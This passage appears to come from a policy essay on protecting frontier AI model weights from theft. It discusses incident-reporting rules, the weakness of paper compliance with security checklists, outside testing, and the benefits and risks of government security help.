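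Anthropic supports some regulation, and in a June 2026 policy proposal it included the theft of a model's weights in its definition of a "Critical Safety Incident" (Anthropic, 2026). If a law required companies to report such incidents, the government would learn of thefts that a victim might prefer to hide. The theft part of the definition covers only weights that have left the company, so a failed attempt of the kind Khanna asked about would not count.

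Alper reports that President Trump has repeatedly played down the risks and stressed the need to stay ahead of China. A rule that slowed only American laboratories could help Chinese ones catch up, but a Chinese laboratory that could steal the weights would not need to catch up by its own work. A better objection to such a rule is that lawmakers don't know how to write it. A company could meet a checklist for SL4 on paper while six of its ten controls had weaknesses that no inspector understood. A requirement to let qualified outsiders attack the system and report the results to the government would be harder to satisfy with paperwork.

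Help from the government is less controversial. Rosen wants agencies to give the laboratories classified threat assessments and specialised security staff. A company can't easily defend itself against techniques it isn't allowed to know about. When Anthropic announced the third version of its policy, it recalled that it had expected some defences, such as preventing states from misusing its models, to be difficult or impossible for one company alone. It had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them.

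Government agencies are not always safe partners, however. The NSA lost its EternalBlue exploit, and hackers have reportedly breached the CIA and FBI. Officials who help protect a laboratory would learn how its defences work and would have to protect that knowledge as carefully as the laboratory protects its weights.
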